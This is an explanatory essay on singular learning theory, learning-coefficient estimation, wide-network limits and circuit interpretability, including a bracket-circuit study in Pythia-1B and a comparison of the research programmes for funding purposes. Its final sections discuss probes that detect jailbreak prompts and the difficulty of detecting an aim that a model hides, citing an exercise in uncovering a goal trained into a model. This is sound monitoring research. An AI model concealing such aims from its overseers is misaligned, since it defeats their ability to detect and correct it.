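Theorists prove what happens when some quantity grows without limit, then have to find out how much of the result holds in a network of ordinary size. Experimenters have a similar problem when they fit a law to small runs and have to hope it extends to large ones.

In singular learning theory, Watanabe's theorem keeps the network fixed as the number of examples, n, increases, while most wide-network theory keeps the data fixed as the layers widen. Developers of language models increase data and parameters together, so scaling up does not necessarily bring a model closer to either limit.

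Applying Watanabe's theorem in SLT to measurements on a language model requires four assumptions. There must be enough data for the main terms of the formula to dominate, and gradient descent must behave roughly like a Bayesian learner. The trained parameters must sit at a local minimum of the loss, and the sampler that estimates λ must properly explore the region around that minimum.

### Enough data

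The free-energy formula leaves out a term that does not grow with the data. In the earlier example, solution A was simple and solution B was more accurate, and B overtook A at about 19,800 examples. Suppose that the omitted term adds 50 to B's free energy and nothing to A's. The two are then equal when

0.01n = 20 log n + 50

which happens near n = 25,300. The formula still picks the right winner in the end, but it puts the switch more than a fifth too early.

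A constant of 50 is not large. It comes from the factor c in the volume law V(ε) ~ c ε^λ. If B has λ = 30 because its loss rises quadratically in 60 directions, a valley about 2.3 times narrower in each direction is enough to produce this constant. A real network may have millions of such directions.

Omitting the constant term matters more when two solutions fit the data equally well, as the two bracket-checking algorithms did. Suppose A and B have the same loss, and the constant term now gives B an advantage of 300. A's advantage from its lower λ is 20 log n, which reaches 300 only at about 3.3 million examples. With fewer examples, the posterior puts more weight on B, despite its higher λ.

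An online essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that networks have so many parameters that the formula's error at a finite n could be enormous. If the omitted constants and λ both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, then scaling up a model and its data together improves the approximation only as fast as log n grows. Going from ten billion examples to a trillion raises log n from 23 to 28.

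The essay adds that the exact result requires an exact singularity. For example, if the loss in one direction is u⁴ + 0.001u², the square dominates very close to zero, and the direction contributes 1/2 to λ. Further out the fourth power dominates, and the contribution looks like 1/4. The two regimes meet where the loss is about a millionth. Since n examples narrow the tolerance on the loss to about 1/n, a learner with ten thousand examples would behave as though the contribution were 1/4, although the limit gives 1/2.

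*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* disputes the common claim that machine learning models are singular in the infinite-data limit and that this singularity controls how they generalize. It also holds that this mistake does not undermine the empirical results. A critic can reject part of the theory and keep the experiments partly because a measurement made at the scale of the actual data can be informative even if the limiting value is different.

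The best-known critique is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), in which he doubts the theory's significance, especially for generalization. One of his objections is that unlimited data leaves nothing to explain, because classical statistics already guarantees that a learner with a limited range of functions will generalize given enough examples. For him, the puzzle is why networks do well with few. A commenter replied that the classical bounds are far too loose to describe real networks. In the same discussion, Murfet treated the accuracy of the large-data formula as a question for experiment. He reported that it had worked surprisingly well at fairly small sample sizes, and he left open whether it would give useful insight into language models.

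Skalse also questioned proponents' hope that the posterior would concentrate where two valleys of low loss cross, so that studying a few special points would show how a network can generalize. He pointed out that this relies on unlimited data and on the loss being analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let two parameters x and y each run from −1 to 1. The central square where both are within 0.1 of zero covers 1 per cent of the area. If the loss is x²y², the settings with loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, lie along the two axes. The central square contains 42 per cent of them at a million examples and 69 per cent at a trillion. If the loss is instead the smaller of x² and y², it is still zero along both axes, but it has kinks, and the central square's share stays near 10 per cent however large n becomes. Many real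 networks also have kinks in their loss because they use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian learning

Skalse rejects the common criticism of SLT that developers train networks by gradient descent and not by Bayesian updating, because he thinks the two are similar in practice. Lecture slides by Louis (2024) give some evidence for this. They describe a bound on a network's error that has been proved only for exact Bayesian training. The bound still gave fairly tight predictions for networks trained with ordinary optimizers on three standard sets of small images, and it rose with the error as researchers randomized more of the labels. That would be surprising if the optimizer strongly affected which functions a network learns. However, safety researchers care about cases where two internal algorithms have the same error, and a bound on the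 error doesn't show which one a network will use.

Murfet thinks the gap is probably wider than Skalse does. Another commenter pointed to networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face), which sometimes memorize the examples when they could have learned the general rule. Skalse answered that a Bayesian learner would also memorize some of the time, so the question is whether the frequencies match. For example, if the free energies of the two solutions differ by 5 in favor of the general rule, the odds against memorization are about 148 to 1, and fewer than one run in a hundred should memorize. If 20 runs in 100 did, gradient descent would not be sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

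Theorists also don't agree on a mechanism that would lead training to the solutions the theory favours. *My impression of singular learning theory* includes the objection that gradient descent might well find broad valleys, but that nothing obvious draws it to singular points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) partly answer this in *Almost Bayesian* by modelling the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that if plain stochastic gradient descent reaches a local steady state, its distribution is effectively a tempered posterior (one that gives the data a different weight), corrected for which regions the process can reach. A large valley with a narrow entrance could therefore have less probability than under the ordinary posterior. But developers of language models usually use more elaborate optimizers, and they may stop training long before it reaches a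 steady state.

One study of grokking applies the Bayesian theory without solving this problem. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, then abruptly starts to generalize after much more training. The dataset stays the same throughout, so a growing n cannot be the cause. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses λ only to rank the solutions that fit the data, and attributes the timing of the change to the optimizer. In the paper's experiments on modular addition, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalization. The paper's claim is narrower than that of earlier work on stages of learning, which relied on an analogy between training steps and extra examples.

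### How the sampler estimates λ

The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced works as follows, starting at the trained parameters w*.

1. Record the loss at w*.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute the slope g of their average loss at the current parameters w.
3. Take a small step downhill, with an extra pull towards w*, and add random noise: w_new = w − (s/2)[nβ g + γ(w − w*)] + √s ξ. Here s is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull, and ξ is a fresh set of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
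4. Repeat this many times, usually in several independent runs. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Researchers usually set β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is then about 72,400. If the average loss is 0.001 above the starting loss, the estimate is about 72.

The large multiplier makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. The estimate assumes that w* is a local minimum, but developers often stop training while the loss is still falling. The sampler's downhill steps then find settings with lower loss than w*. If this lowers the average loss by 0.0004, the estimate drops from 72 to 43. If it lowers the average by more than 0.001, the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for the true λ. Checkpoints from early in training are usually furthest from a minimum, and researchers need these checkpoints to look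 for stages of learning.

The sampler's settings matter too. In a direction where the loss rises as ½Sx², the true contribution to λ is 1/2, but the estimator gives

½ × nβS / (nβS + γ)

With γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.0014 contributes only about 1/4. A smaller γ would increase that contribution, but would also let the sampler move further from w*.

Sharp directions restrict the step size, for the same reason that training overshoots at the edge of stability. If the largest curvature is 200, the sampler's swings grow unless the step size s is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. At that step size, it needs tens of thousands of steps to spread out along the direction with curvature 0.0014, and a shorter run gives too low an estimate. Random batches also add noise that the formula leaves out. Sampling problems occur in real networks too, where standard SGLD draws on Pythia-1B leave the region in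 which the model's predictions are preserved.

Researchers can check the estimator on networks whose λ they know. Miki Aoyagi has derived exact values of λ for deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues ran their estimator on such networks with up to 100 million parameters. But these networks have no nonlinear activation functions, so accuracy there doesn't guarantee accuracy on a transformer.

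Theorists are extending the list of known cases. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and describes it as a shopping problem. One example is a network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units that use the smooth function tanh, where the correct output is always zero. The customer has a budget of 100, one unit for each input weight, and can buy up to 100 items. The items cost 1, 3, 5 and so on, because those are the orders at which tanh has non-zero derivatives at zero. The first ten items cost exactly 100, and λ is at most half the number of items bought, so it is at most 5. A regular model with the same number of weights, 200, would have λ = 100.

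The bound matches the previously known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with several. Aoyagi has also found λ for some networks with ReLU units, so the theory can handle some networks whose activation functions have kinks.

Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks whose hidden units square their input. For K units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has

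λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

as long as the network is not too wide. Each unit has d + p weights, and one direction is free because the network can scale the input weights up and the output weight down. With 10 units, 22 inputs and 11 outputs, λ is 160, hardly less than the 165 of a regular model. A solution that uses only five distinct units can have λ = 80. So the generic formula finds little slack, and most of it comes from special solutions. Cullen and colleagues present the formula as a reference point, because units that stand in special algebraic relations can lower λ further.

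These exact results test the sampler and the mathematics of λ. They don't test whether gradient descent follows the posterior.

### Whether a low λ means a simple function

Skalse's main objection would remain even if all four assumptions held. SLT shows that a Bayesian learner comes to prefer solutions with low λ, but this explains good generalization only if those solutions are also sensible functions. He illustrated the problem with a model of 15 parameters, which *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* writes as

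f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Skalse argued that if the only example were the point (1, 1), the model would favour a complicated solution such as x⁴, because more parameters can change there without affecting the function.

The example does not quite work, because every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2 when the loss is averaged over many inputs. Each of the five coefficients adds exactly 1/2 to λ. If the correct coefficient is zero, the loss is a squared product, whose exponent is 1/2. If it is not zero, only the product has to stay the same, which constrains one direction. A smaller, logarithmic factor in the volume distinguishes the polynomials and favours the constant function.

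A simpler model, f(x) = (1 − u²)x⁴ with one parameter u, supports his logic. At u = 1 the function is zero everywhere, and the loss near that point rises as the square of the change in u, so λ = 1/2. At u = 0 the function is x⁴, and the loss near that point rises as u⁴, so λ = 1/4 and the more complicated function has the lower λ.

Murfet accepted that such models exist. He said that λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, not the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that SLT ignores how parameters map to functions. The value of λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution, so an odd map leads to odd preferences among functions.

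The disagreement narrowed once Murfet separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse said that this described his criticism exactly. Murfet also conceded that some readers had wrongly concluded from introductory writing on SLT that it had settled the second question.

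Liam Carroll, who had written one of those introductions, thought the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse agreed that they almost certainly do in neural networks. Under Kurumadani's rule, for example, a function that needs all 100 tanh units has λ = 100, while the zero function has λ = 5. Elsewhere Carroll described the theory's account of transitions in small two-layer networks as a starting point for generalizing to deeper ones.

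Skalse instead prefers the explanation that the map from parameters to functions in neural networks is exponentially biased towards simple functions, and that gradient descent roughly samples from the parameter settings that fit the data. A commenter replied that a similar argument applies to any simple map, including polynomials that generalize badly, so it does not explain what is special about neural networks.

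This does limited damage to the safety programme, because steering a network between two algorithms requires knowing which has the lower λ in that network, not whether that algorithm is simpler in any absolute sense. Murfet saw SLT's value in understanding transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse thought it might help there.

### Finite networks as coarse versions of infinite ones

In wide-network theory, the corresponding assumption is the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network is a coarse version of a network with infinitely wide layers. The real network is like the grid of points that weather forecasters use in place of the continuous atmosphere, where a finer grid gives an answer closer to that of the continuous equations.

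Experimenters can test this by training networks of several widths. If widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 gave losses of 2.40, 2.30, 2.25 and 2.225, each doubling of the width would halve the improvement, and the losses would be approaching 2.20. A theorist who had calculated 2.20 for the infinite network could then be fairly confident in that result. Losses of 2.40, 2.30, 2.20 and 2.10 would show no sign of a limit. The calculation would also fail to describe real networks if their losses settled on a different value as width increased. Experimenters should also check internal quantities, such as how similarly the network represents two inputs, because a network can be close to its limit in one respect and far from it in another.

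Results can also depend on which limit is taken, including whether depth grows with width and how fast. NTK and μP give different infinite networks, and only the μP network learns features. Evidence that real networks approach one limit therefore doesn't necessarily support theories that use another.

The learning-rate results hold at finite widths, although the theorem describes only what happens as width goes to infinity and gives no error bound for the copy of GPT-3 with a width of 256. One likely reason is that averages over N random units typically vary by about 1/√N, which is 6 per cent at that width. The loss is also flat near the best learning rate, so a small error in the rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. If doubling the best rate raised the loss by 0.04, a rate 6 per cent too high would raise it by only about 0.0003.

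The method also needs only the best learning rate to stay stable across widths, not the loss at that rate. A rough approximation can therefore be good enough, but this doesn't prove that the best rate will be stable for every setting or architecture. A developer can check by tuning at two small widths and seeing whether the best rate moves. Successful transfer of learning rates is also only weak evidence that the small model has learned the same features as the large one, which a safety researcher would care about more.

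Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to have explicit limits on where it applies. They expect theirs to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks that matter.

### What interpretability assumes in place of a limit

Mechanistic interpretability methods rely on three simplifying assumptions instead of theorems about an infinite limit. They assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space (linearity), that a small part of the network carries out a given behaviour (locality), and that few concepts are active at once (sparsity). Like a limit, each assumption makes an intractable object manageable, but each may be only approximately true.

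The J-lens uses an average of slopes, and a slope describes a function exactly only for tiny steps. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a large step, so the successful swaps that Gurnee and colleagues reported are evidence that the linear approximation extends much further than calculus guarantees. The other swaps may have failed because of nonlinearity or an imperfect choice of directions. A network could also store some concepts in a form other than separate directions. For example, it might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, and a method that looks for separate directions could find seven features but miss their order.

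Locality lets researchers test one part at a time. But suppose either of two attention heads can do a job alone. Deleting one changes nothing because the other takes over, so a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Sparsity can be put in numbers. Imagine an activation of 1,000 numbers in which each concept has its own random direction. Two such directions overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. To read one concept, a researcher measures how far the activation extends along its direction, and every other active concept adds a small error. With k others active at equal strength, the errors combine to about

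√(k / 1,000)

of the signal. With 50 active concepts the error is 22 per cent, and the reading is usable. With 1,000 it is as large as the signal. The share of concepts active at once thus plays the part that 1/N plays in wide-network theory, and the method becomes exact as the share approaches zero.

A theorist can widen a network to approach the limit, but an auditor can't make a finished model sparser without changing it. Gao's team did something like taking the limit by training new models with few connections, but this doesn't show whether ordinary models contain equally small circuits. Sparse autoencoders can't settle this on their own, because their training penalty favours a sparse description whether or not the network works that way.

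### Noticing a failure

Wide-network theory is the easiest to check, because researchers can vary the width and compare the results with the calculation. The NTK limit failed such a test when researchers measured the kernel changing during training in networks that learn features.

Interpretability researchers find out when an intervention doesn't have the effect they expected, often on the same day. But they can miss a mechanism outside their explanation. For example, an explanation of a circuit can pass every test on the prompts they chose and still leave out a part that operates only on other inputs.

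An SLT researcher has a harder task, since the sampler returns a number whether or not the assumptions hold. Negative estimates are a warning, as are rankings that change with the sampler's settings. Estimates that disagree with known values on simple networks would suggest a problem with the estimator, and posterior odds that don't match the results of many training runs would suggest a problem with the assumption about gradient descent. But a single failed prediction on a large model could come from any of the four assumptions. An experiment can also appear to succeed when part of it has failed. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet had to measure λ again to see that it had not moved as intended.

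Experimenters without a general theory extrapolate from the runs they have done, so they have no idealization to check. They learn that a scaling law has failed after paying for a larger run that misses the forecast. If they predict that a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested, they may learn that they were wrong only from users.

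## Are loss geometry and circuits complements or substitutes?

SLT researchers estimate λ for an attention head, and interpretability researchers delete the head's output, to learn how much the network depends on that head. If the results always matched, a funder could drop one of the methods. Ji and colleagues compared the results in Pythia-1B, in what they describe as the first such test on a pretrained language model.

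### A circuit found without geometry

In the bracket-closing task, the model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and must predict the right closing bracket wherever one comes next. A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a list of the open brackets, called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the list and removes the latest one at each closing bracket. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can calculate what a network should track at every position. Pythia-1B ranks the correct closing bracket first only about 60 per cent of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too.

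The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each token separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues used interventions alone to assign 26 of them to a five-stage circuit. The circuit encodes each bracket, updates the stack, finds the type of the latest unmatched opening bracket, maps that type to its closing bracket, and shapes the final prediction. When the team edited eight early components to remove the directions that carry the stack's contents, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 58 per cent or more. The account is incomplete, since the variables the team named preserve about 76 per cent of the model's preference for the right bracket over a wrong one.

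The team then measured the loss geometry of every component at 154 checkpoints, from initialization to the end of training.

### Why a weight change is an intervention

A small change to the weights of one attention head affects the rest of the network only through that head's output. If a researcher records the altered output, restores the old weights and patches the recording into the original network, she gets exactly the prediction that the altered weights gave. Such a weight change is therefore a form of the patching that interpretability researchers already do. The reverse does not always hold, because researchers can patch in outputs that no single weight change would produce on every input.

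Deleting a component is also a move in parameter space. Ji and colleagues set the component's output weights to zero, which is one large step in one direction, while the geometric measurements average over many small steps in random directions. They scored both with the same loss K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the changed model's predictions are from the trained model's. K is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be negative, so the checkpoint is guaranteed to be a minimum.

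### Separating curvature from everything else

Let r be the size of a random step, as a fraction of the typical size of the weights. Averaged over directions, the loss for small steps is

K(r) ≈ A r² + B r⁴

The odd powers cancel because every direction is as likely as its opposite. A is half the trace of the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how steeply the model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. The trace sums the curvature over all directions. Statisticians used this quantity long before anyone applied SLT to networks, so the interesting question for SLT is how much B and the higher terms add beyond A.

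To isolate B, the team measured the loss at r and at r/2 along the same directions. Halving r divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so

K(r) − 4K(r/2) = ¾ B r⁴

With invented values of A = 0.05, B = 0.04 and r = 0.2, the two losses are 0.002064 and 0.000504. Subtracting four times the second from the first leaves 0.000048, which gives B = 0.04 again. Curvature accounts for 97 per cent of the first loss.

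The usual SGLD sampler could not produce suitable steps. All 48 chains that Ji and colleagues ran with the standard settings left the region where the model keeps its predictions. At the smaller of two step sizes, the chains typically moved the weights by about three times the weights' usual size. Nearly all of this movement came from the sampler's random noise, but the small pull of the loss was enough to fit the model to the test batch, so most estimates of λ were negative. A restraint strong enough to hold the chains in place would have outweighed the loss and almost entirely determined the estimate. The team instead drew random steps directly, rejected any that changed the predictions too much, and gave more weight to the remaining steps with lower loss. At r = 0.025, the average loss matched the value predicted from curvature alone to within 0.04 per cent.

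### How well the two accounts agreed

At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of deleting them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A harder test is whether geometry and causal effect change at the same times. For each component, the team took the changes in both between neighbouring checkpoints, removed what they could predict from the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and calculated the rank correlation between what remained. For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97 per cent of components.

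Much of this agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. The table repeats the comparison, replacing the component's own deletion effect with the median across all components.

| Geometric quantity | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

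The Fisher trace of a head follows the average component almost as well as the head itself. For another component chosen at random, the association is 0.26. The association was also nearly as strong outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56), so it could not have been used to identify the circuit's 26 components.

One reason is that a component's geometry depends on the rest of the network. When the team divided each change in the trace among its causes, later layers accounted for 44 per cent, earlier layers for 35 per cent and the component's own weights for only 21 per cent. So when a head's geometry jumps, the cause may be elsewhere in the network.

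The gain Fisher does much better. It measures how sharply the loss rises when a researcher turns a component's output slightly up or down. Deleting a component turns its output down to zero, so the gain Fisher is a gentler version of the same intervention. Interpretability researchers could use it without accepting any of SLT, and they would not have to choose a replacement for a deleted output. Once the team accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace carried almost no further information about deletion effects.

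The count of constrained directions is the closest of these measurements to λ. Directions with curvature well above a threshold each contribute about one half, and those well below it contribute almost nothing. The count followed causal changes outside the circuit (0.47) but barely followed them inside it (0.09). A one-parameter model shows why. Suppose the output is sθ with unit noise, and training has found θ = 1. The loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and 4.5 when s is 3. Circuit components mostly grew stronger along directions that the data had already constrained, and a count of directions does not measure that growth.

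The count also depended on the threshold. Lowering it by a factor of 100 raised the count about sixteenfold, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between constrained and free directions.

### SLT beyond curvature

In this model, SLT added little to ordinary curvature. Ranking the components by estimated λ and by Fisher trace gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997, but this was expected because the team used a setting at which the two are nearly proportional in theory. The stronger evidence comes from settings where the λ estimate behaves like a count. In those settings, the quartic term made up about 0.03 per cent of the estimate, and B did not help identify which components mattered.

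Two results are more favourable to SLT. The SGLD estimates followed the growth of a real internal feature, the distance back to the latest unmatched opening bracket, even though the chains had moved far from the trained model. The partial correlation was 0.46, and no local measurement matched it. But the correlation disappeared when the team compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. An estimate can apparently follow the general course of development in a large model without measuring λ or showing when a particular change occurred.

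The other result concerns redundancy. Suppose a network computes a + b − ab with both a and b equal to 1. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, and deleting both reduces it to 0. Around this point the squared error is u²v², where u and v are the changes in a and b. The error stays at zero when only one of them changes, and its curvature at this point is zero in every direction, so the dependence between a and b appears only in the higher-order terms. A theory of singular points ought to help here. Ji and colleagues measured such terms for 43 pairs of circuit components and correlated them with how far the effect of each joint deletion departed from the sum of the separate effects. After they accounted for curvature, the correlation was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is weak, but it held up on three fresh batches of strings.

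Redundancy was common in the circuit. At step 32,000, deleting all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, from 3.55, while the effects of deleting each head alone added up to only 0.08. The summed Fisher traces of these heads tracked the separate effects but did not reflect the joint one. A researcher has to perturb components together to find such groups, and 144 components make 10,296 pairs. Ji and colleagues chose their 43 pairs using the circuit, so they relied on interpretability to decide where to measure the geometry.

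It is unknown how much of this carries over to other tasks. When the team scored brackets in more natural text, the final-checkpoint correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and it was negative among attention heads. That sample had only 177 scored positions, and the team had not identified a circuit for it, so noise or a different mechanism could explain some of the fall. The result also depends on the units used to measure weight changes. With another reasonable choice, the two correlations were 0.86 and 0.56, although the true λ does not depend on units. The study covers one training run, and its correlations link changes over the same interval, so they do not show that geometry gives early warning of a circuit. Brackets were also a convenient choice because they have a known algorithm to check against, which deception lacks.

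### What each side could give the other

There is a case for combining the programmes even if λ does not match deletion effects. Simon and colleagues also want theory to explain how mechanisms develop during training. They hope to use it to test interpretability assumptions, including the assumption that networks build complex computations from simpler parts that researchers can study separately. The redundant heads show how this assumption can fail. With a theory that predicted when training produces backups, interpretability researchers would know when they can rely on single deletions.

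Interpretability has already helped theorists by finding a result that their simplest theory, the NTK limit, cannot easily explain. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal representation of the board. When they edited this representation, the network's predictions changed accordingly. In the NTK limit, units barely change from their random initialization, and random units that detect the state of the board would be extremely rare.

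SLT has also provided leads for finding circuits. The best example is the bracket circuit that Timaeus found in a small model. Such a lead saves time only if an ordinary search would have missed the circuit or found it later, and nobody has measured whether that happens.

Resolution makes a different argument for combining SLT with other work. Its founders think SLT might supply the "knobs" of training, but they expect the settings to come from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Mathematicians may be able to prove that honest argument is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is of little use if training never reaches that strategy. Researchers could use a theory of learning to predict which strategies training will reach.

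The reward-model experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet shows why both halves matter, because their intervention worked but their first setting did damage they had to correct by hand. This argument supports funding SLT alongside oversight research, but it is weaker support for funding it alongside interpretability, since the two can compete for the same job, such as making reward models less swayed by style.

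### The argument from toy models

Critics of deep learning theory accept that interpretability needs ideas from outside, but say that the useful ones came from very simple models. Their main example is superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts that sparse autoencoders try to untangle. For example, three concepts can be stored in a plane by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is active, with strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −½. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these errors, so two coordinates can store three concepts without error when one is active at a time. If two concepts are active at once, each reads as ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works when concepts are rarely active together.

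Anyone with school trigonometry can follow this, and sparse autoencoders grew out of it. Critics point out that at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. They add that one can derive much of μP from simple linear networks, without the long calculations theorists published.

Supporters of SLT can reply that it later explained quantitatively the abrupt changes in toy models of superposition during training. This is a real achievement, but the autoencoders did not depend on it. The toy model shows that a network could store concepts in superposition, but it doesn't predict which concepts a large model will learn, or when. A more mathematical theory might fill that gap.

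The bracket study mostly supports the critics. Its most useful measurements are Fisher information and small changes in a component's output, which require calculus but not algebraic geometry. The critics would be wrong if higher-order terms mattered more in other tasks, particularly those where components compensate for one another.

### What this means for joint funding

The earlier formulas for combining programmes covered two extremes, in which a safety result needs both programmes or either one is enough. More generally, let a be the worth of success in SLT alone, b the worth of success in interpretability alone, and a + b + c the worth of both. Then

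expected value = p_A a + p_B b + P(both) c

where p_A and p_B are the chances of success and P(both) is the chance that both succeed. If c is positive the programmes are complements, and if it is negative they are substitutes. When successes are independent, an extra percentage point on SLT's chances is worth 0.01 × (a + p_B c). The table uses invented numbers, with a = 10.

| Relation | c | Worth of the extra point if p_B = 0.4 | If p_B = 0.6 |
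|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | +20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Substitutes | −10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A funder who has invested heavily in interpretability should find SLT more attractive in the first case and less attractive in the last. Success in one programme is probably correlated with success in the other, because both fail if networks contain no structure simple enough for people to describe. The probability that both succeed is then higher than p_A × p_B, so c has a larger effect, whether it is positive or negative.

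The evidence on single components puts c near the substitutes end, because deleting a component or slightly changing its output already gives most of what the geometry gives. The results on pairs suggest a small positive c, provided that interpretability researchers choose the pairs. Under the knobs-and-settings argument, c could be large and positive, but for SLT and oversight rather than SLT and interpretability. If the critics are right about toy models, the best use of funds is to put a few theoretically minded people on interpretability teams, and the heavier mathematics has to be worth funding without any added value from interpretability.

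Even a positive c does not settle whether one organisation should house both programmes. Resolution's founders think it should, because if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that exchange ideas every six months would manage only a handful of exchanges before then. But Ji, Wang and Sun, who work at a university, combined the two approaches using a public model, its public checkpoints and the open-source sampling library that Timaeus maintains. They found the circuit first and measured the geometry afterwards. To test whether SLT saves interpretability researchers any work, a funder could pay for a study in the reverse order, in which one team uses geometry to list the components that matter for an unstudied behaviour and another team, without seeing the list, looks for the circuit by intervention.

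## What has each programme delivered, and how soon could more come?

Until somebody runs that study, a funder can look at each programme's record. A result deserves more credit if a developer of leading models has used it, and if it did better than the simplest method for the same job. Almost any new tool looks impressive without that comparison, but a detector that catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests is a poor investment if a one-line rule catches 99 per cent.

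### What developers already use

The experimental programme has delivered the most results. Developers plan training runs with fitted scaling laws. They also rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from scores that reflect people's preferences. Resolution calls RLHF "today's primary alignment technique", and developers adopted it without a theory of what it does inside a network.

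Newer experimental results have less of a track record. In work by Chen and colleagues on an early version of Opus 4.8, the best dataset an AI agent found did nearly as well as Anthropic's own alignment training but did not beat it.

Comparisons with simpler methods also automatically favour this programme, because trying things out usually is the simpler method. Resolution objects that most of the AI companies' alignment methods work without giving any principled idea of when they will fail. A long list of adopted techniques shows that developers found them useful on the models they had, but it is weaker evidence that the techniques will work on much more capable models.

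### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In the best-known comparison for interpretability, published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. The test included prompts with jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. They chose a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less prone to this.

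The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. It tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. Some were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The reported score was the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

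The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training prompts. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to beat the probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

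Another measurement suggests why. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score hardly changed on familiar prompts but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where it went from ranking about one pair of prompts in a thousand wrongly to about one in twenty. The reconstructions therefore lacked information that the detector needed.

SAEs did help the team clean the data. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two training sets very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such accidental differences helped the linear probe too, which tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns and poor data about as well. A companion essay, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*,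 describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong rival method.

Smith and colleagues report one exception, in which an Anthropic team found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, where the evidence may be spread over a whole prompt. They think a better-designed ordinary probe would probably remove that advantage too.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested something more basic, whether SAEs find the true features, using artificial data in which those features were known. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. This suggests that Google DeepMind's team had been improving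 the wrong measure before it decided to stop pursuing better reconstruction.

Reading a model's internals may still be useful. Linear probes do this too, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use them to monitor leading models cheaply. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should find. Nobody has labelled examples of an aim that a model is hiding, which is why supporters still want tools like SAEs that need no labels. Even for this task, a simpler method can do well. In one exercise, teams tried to discover an aim that researchers had trained into a model, and searching text by its meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

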